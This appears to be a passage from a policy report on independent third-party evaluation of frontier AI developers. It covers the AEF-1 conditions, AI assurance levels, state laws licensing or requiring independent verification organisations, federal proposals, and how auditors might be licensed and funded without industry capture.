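Evaluators have tried to agree on terms they could all insist on. The AI Evaluator Forum's *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* was published in a first version dated December 2025. A shared minimum could help a small evaluator refuse bad terms, because the developer would find it harder to find a less demanding evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 as a sign of growing agreement about the conditions evaluators need. They also cite it when discussing the common complaint that developers want results too quickly.

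Several of the people behind AEF-1, including Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce and Charles Foster of METR, also contributed to a much longer paper a month later. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a whole company, including its information security, its internal use of AI and the way it makes decisions about safety. Their paper grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

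| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best that evaluators were then doing, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended starting point for all advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's assumptions checked, across more of its systems | Not yet feasible |
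| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels help explain what METR's work can support. Its investigation at OpenAI used much more private material than an ordinary pre-release test. But the investigators had to accept OpenAI's word on several points, such as why it had chosen the dates, and they looked at one incident instead of the whole company. Six people with access to Anthropic's internal systems should be able to get closer to AAL-2. Nobody can yet assure a sceptic like Gyges that a company has not hidden something important.

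Brundage and colleagues also recommend rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs, in either direction. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A strict waiting period could have kept UK AISI from hiring some recruits from the labs when it needed them.

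An audit of a developer could also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper suggests that findings expire automatically once the facts behind them no longer hold. This would be a large change for evaluators that now publish a single report on each model.

Developers have not bound themselves to standards this detailed. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, it contains a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign it. The phrase "where appropriate" appears to leave the decision to the company, as does the clause on outside tests in OpenAI's own safety framework.

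## Laws that license or require private evaluators

The Paris Call is voluntary, but in 2026 several American states passed laws on private evaluators, and members of Congress proposed two federal schemes. Most of these measures rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. The measures differ most in whether a developer has to hire an evaluator.

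### How an independent verification organization works

In an IVO scheme, the government sets criteria for evaluators, such as expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. It licenses the bodies that qualify and can withdraw their licences. The licensed bodies carry out the evaluations. Many countries use a similar system for car inspections, in which government-approved garages examine the vehicles.

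Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to supply evidence and leave decisions to regulators, courts and insurers. Each finding would apply to one version of a system in one kind of use. A model might need an IVO's check when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when the employer uses it to draft emails. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to judge, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

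### What the state laws compel

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut HB 5222 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2026 | July 2026 | May 2026 |
| Must developers use an evaluator? | No | Yes, every year, if they are large | No |
| Who approves evaluators | Government Operations Agency | No licensing body | Department of Consumer Protection |
| What evaluators check | Risks of AI systems and models | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | Whether models meet standards for preventing harm |
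| Main dates | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Pilot from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |

**California.** The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets a January 2028 deadline for publishing the criteria and procedures for certifying independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no date for approving the first one. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported instead that the state must certify IVOs by January 2028.

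An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" standards for AI systems, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law has no such commission.

Since no company has to hire an IVO, the law's effect depends on whether companies see a benefit in hiring one. An audit might help a company defend itself in a lawsuit over harm from its AI system. If the audit followed a standard identified under the law, it is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. Insurers or large customers might also ask for an assessment.

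IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any changes in their funding or governance, but they do not have to report their findings. A company could therefore commission an assessment and keep an unfavorable result private without breaking this law. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly outside audits of the largest developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They date its signing to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The bill passed with support from both parties, 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

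The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework rules do not cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer's auditor checks whether it has complied with these rules and examines its internal controls, but does not have to test a model. If a framework promises outside testing only where the company thinks it necessary, the auditor can ask whether the company ever considered the need for a test, but cannot insist on one. SaferAI gave low scores to the frameworks that companies had published by 2025, which suggests that a developer could pass its audit by keeping fairly weak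 promises.

The law gives auditors much stronger rights than evaluators get under a voluntary agreement. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read this material on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

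Redactions could remove a lot, as they did from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in October. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. State officials might also see only a redacted copy. The law allows redactions in the copy they request, although another clause allows for the possibility that they hold an unredacted one. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the software reseller Carahsoft.

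**Connecticut.** One section of HB 5222, a long consumer-protection law, creates a pilot programme for IVOs. The department can approve up to five, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), and a policy research institute will evaluate the results.

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant to the pilot proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets it would use. Kalkar and colleagues instead describe the pilot as using risk standards set by the state. Having applicants propose their own standards lets the state compare different approaches before choosing one. It also gives applicants a reason to propose targets that their future clients can easily meet, so the quality of the department's review matters a great deal. The department must review the applications "within available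 appropriations", which may mean little or no extra money.

The pilot covers more kinds of harm than the Illinois audits, including property damage and data privacy breaches. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass can use the result to support their defence in civil cases.

Two other states have taken smaller steps. Virginia commissioned a study of whether independent verification organisations would be useful. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would let evaluators apply to the attorney general for a licence and choose which risks to assess.

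The state schemes could work together. A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois might choose one that California has approved, because the approval would help show that the auditor is competent. California's agency must also try to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits that companies have commissioned under similar rules.

### Two federal proposals

On 2 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would make CAISI the main licensor of IVOs, which would audit the most advanced models twice a year for catastrophic risks. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

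The FRONTIER AI Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and CAISI would develop evaluation methods and standards.

By October, the first proposal was still a discussion draft and the second had only been introduced. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters of the FRONTIER AI Act will probably have to reintroduce it.

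Both proposals would go further than Illinois by requiring regular risk assessments. But Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a new model about every two months. An IVO that visited every six months would find about three new models each time, and the public could easily be using them already. A fixed timetable works better for checking how a company is run, which changes more slowly.

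The legal protection for IVOs is useful because, without it, a small non-profit might refuse to assess a powerful model if one missed danger could bankrupt it. But the protection would also cover careless evaluators, because carelessness is not usually wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues prefer to protect only auditors that follow established good practice.

A federal law might replace the state audits even without overriding the state laws that require them. Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules include equivalent requirements for audits and incident reports.

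### Public and private auditors in other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who conducts audits in nine high-risk settings, eight American and one European. It divides each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

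Public bodies tended to do more where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify or the evidence was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. Private auditing was more common where there were many products to check and the tests were well established.

Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI as follows:

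| Type of audit | Suggested auditor |
|---|---|
| Company governance and most security checks | Private firms under public oversight |
| Standard tests that need only a model's outputs | Private firms under public oversight |
| Deep tests for critical risks, with access inside the model | Public bodies or auditors they appoint |

The Illinois audits belong in the first row. The federal assessments would probably belong in the last row if they involved deep testing. A licence alone would not make an IVO suitable for such testing. Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors whom a public body appoints from those whom the audited company selects. If a developer can choose any licensed IVO, the one it chooses still has a reason to please the developer.

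The study describes how nine systems work but doesn't measure how well they work, and an arrangement can be common for historical reasons rather than because it works well. The study gives some support to a gradual approach. In several industries, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, which helped them write clearer guidelines and, over time, hand more auditing to private firms.

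### From testing models to licensing testers

CAISI now tests models itself under agreements with five developers. If it licensed private evaluators, it would also need staff who can check an applicant's finances, security and expertise, and who can recognise poor work in a finished report.

Kalkar and colleagues want licensors to review a random sample of assessments, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. If a report was weak, the licensor would set a deadline for corrections or order the evaluator to repeat the work at its own expense. An IVO that failed repeatedly could lose its licence. Each licence would cover only particular kinds of work, so an organisation licensed to check AI tutors could not automatically test a model's hacking ability.

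They suggest borrowing an idea from forensic science, where examiners sometimes receive test cases mixed in with their ordinary work. CAISI could similarly give evaluators a model with a known hidden fault and see who finds it.

Supervising auditors usually takes fewer people than auditing directly. Stein and colleagues scaled staff numbers from other industries to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. They estimated that an aviation-style system would need 600 to 900 public staff, while systems like those for radio devices and accounting would need fewer than 30. They call the estimates rough, and the AI industry has since grown considerably.

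They also expect a supervisor to need more generalists, but their figures are mixed. Technical specialists make up no more than 20% of the relevant staff in securities regulation, but 70% to 90% in the oversight of accountants. Checking an auditor's judgement can evidently require much the same skill as doing the audit, so CAISI would need to keep people who understand testing.

It is less clear whether CAISI should keep testing models as well. Kalkar and colleagues think a licensor should not run evaluations, because of the conflict of interest. If CAISI and an IVO both missed the same danger, CAISI would have a reason not to punish the IVO. But CAISI can use classified information that most private evaluators cannot, and its staff could lose their skills if they stopped testing. The FRONTIER AI Act would give licensing to the Commerce Department and standards to CAISI, but this would only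 partly separate the jobs because CAISI is part of that department.

A licensor also needs agreed standards to apply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Engineers can usually specify how a nuclear plant might fail, but it is much harder to list in advance the ways a general-purpose model might fail or help someone do harm. For now, a licence could show that an evaluator has qualified staff and manages its conflicts of interest, but not that its method reliably predicts danger. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what licensors can already verify and add requirements as the methods improve.

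CAISI's recent history, including the halt to its public reports, also suggests that an administration with similar control over a licensor could favour friendly evaluators or threaten the licence of one that embarrassed it. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk. The licensor could instead be a body outside government, like ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. Kalkar and colleagues add that such a body might avoid government salary caps, which make it harder to hire AI specialists.

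### Who pays

An evaluator with a licence, good access and skilled staff may still be reluctant to offend the company that pays it. Other industries have tried to solve this problem in several ways, and most of the examples below come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Example | Who chooses the reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays directly | Credit ratings before 2008 | The company | The reviewer wants repeat business |
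| The company pays for a review that a regulator orders | British "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The regulator or the company | Reviews happen only when the regulator asks |
| Companies pay compulsory fees to a public agency | American drug approval | The agency does the review | The agency relies partly on the industry's money |
| Companies pay voluntarily into a separate body | Meta's Oversight Board | The body does the review | The company can stop adding money |
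| Government and industry share the cost | The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | Independent committees | Both funders may have interests in the result |
| Taxpayers pay | UK AISI | The institute does the review | Ministers control the budget |

Credit ratings show what can go wrong when AI developers pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, and many risky mortgage securities ended up with the top grade.

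Illinois prohibits developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. California also bans payment tied to results and allows reasonable market rates. But the developer still chooses its auditor. An Illinois developer that receives a harsh report must pay the agreed fee, but it can hire a different auditor the following year, and the auditor knows this when it writes the report.

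The Illinois act's definitions do not cover "financial interest" either. Owning shares should clearly count, but it is less clear whether a consultancy such as Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit the company. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule that would stop IVOs from selling advice to the developers they assess.

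Companies can pay evaluators in forms other than cash. METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from the company. A rule on fees might not cover such support.

**A pooled levy.** Under the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, IVOs would bid for work by submitting a test plan to the fund's administrator. A committee would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block that work.

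The main precedent cited for this plan supports only part of it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors, is funded by compulsory fees on companies and brokers, which shows that Congress can make an industry pay for oversight. But the companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the precedent does not show that a third body can successfully assign them.

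A levy would be affordable. If five developers each had two assessments a year, and each assessment used as much computing as METR's investigation, the computing would cost about $4 million a year, before staff costs. That is more than a quarter of CAISI's current budget but very little for the largest AI companies.

The shortage of evaluators is a bigger problem. If only two or three organisations can test for a particular danger, and one already works for the developer, the administrator will have little choice of evaluator. Outside testers also build up knowledge over months, as UK AISI did with OpenAI's safeguards, and regularly changing evaluators would lose some of it. Longer fixed assignments would preserve more of that knowledge, and the developer still could not dismiss an evaluator for a harsh report.

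A publicly funded evaluator does not depend on developers for its income, but it may have to please ministers, and its budget can fall well behind that of the industry it tests. CAISI has both problems. Stein and colleagues recommend funding institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. This would make it harder for the government or the industry to cut off an evaluator's funding completely, as long as neither could set conditions on the work.

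Of these options, a compulsory levy with independent assignment deals most directly with the conflict of interest. None of the three state laws appears to create such a levy, and California's and Illinois's expressly allow developers to pay their evaluators.

### The case for IVOs and the fear of capture

The main practical argument for IVOs is that governments have too few experts. Brundage and colleagues argue that using private auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments for the necessary skill, staff and speed. Private bodies can usually pay more and hire faster than governments. If there are several of them and the law protects their right to publish, no single official can stop all public reporting on AI models.

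The public seems to like the idea. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, so it had an interest in the survey's result. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but such standards would not necessarily involve private evaluators.

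Industry could capture private evaluators, partly because the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with developers' own staff. Kalkar and colleagues worry that people who share the same training, friends and ideas about risk will overlook the same problems. They propose that evaluators disclose their interests and withdraw from cases where they or close relatives own shares in the company being evaluated.

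Companies can also influence the rules. California's working groups on evaluation standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and competitors may challenge one another's claims, but they may also share an interest in cheap, easy tests.

Kalkar and colleagues see the focus on catastrophic risk as another sign of industry influence. They point to a bill Anthropic proposed to Congress in October 2026. It would allow government action only when an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most of the harm that AI does to job applicants or patients would not meet that threshold.

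Legislators may choose such a threshold for reasons other than industry influence. Illinois legislators imposed audits on the same companies and still defined catastrophic risk similarly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Because evaluators are scarce, they may do the most good by concentrating on the worst outcomes. But a developer that passed such an audit could advertise the result to hospitals or employers, even though the auditor had not examined the everyday risks they face.
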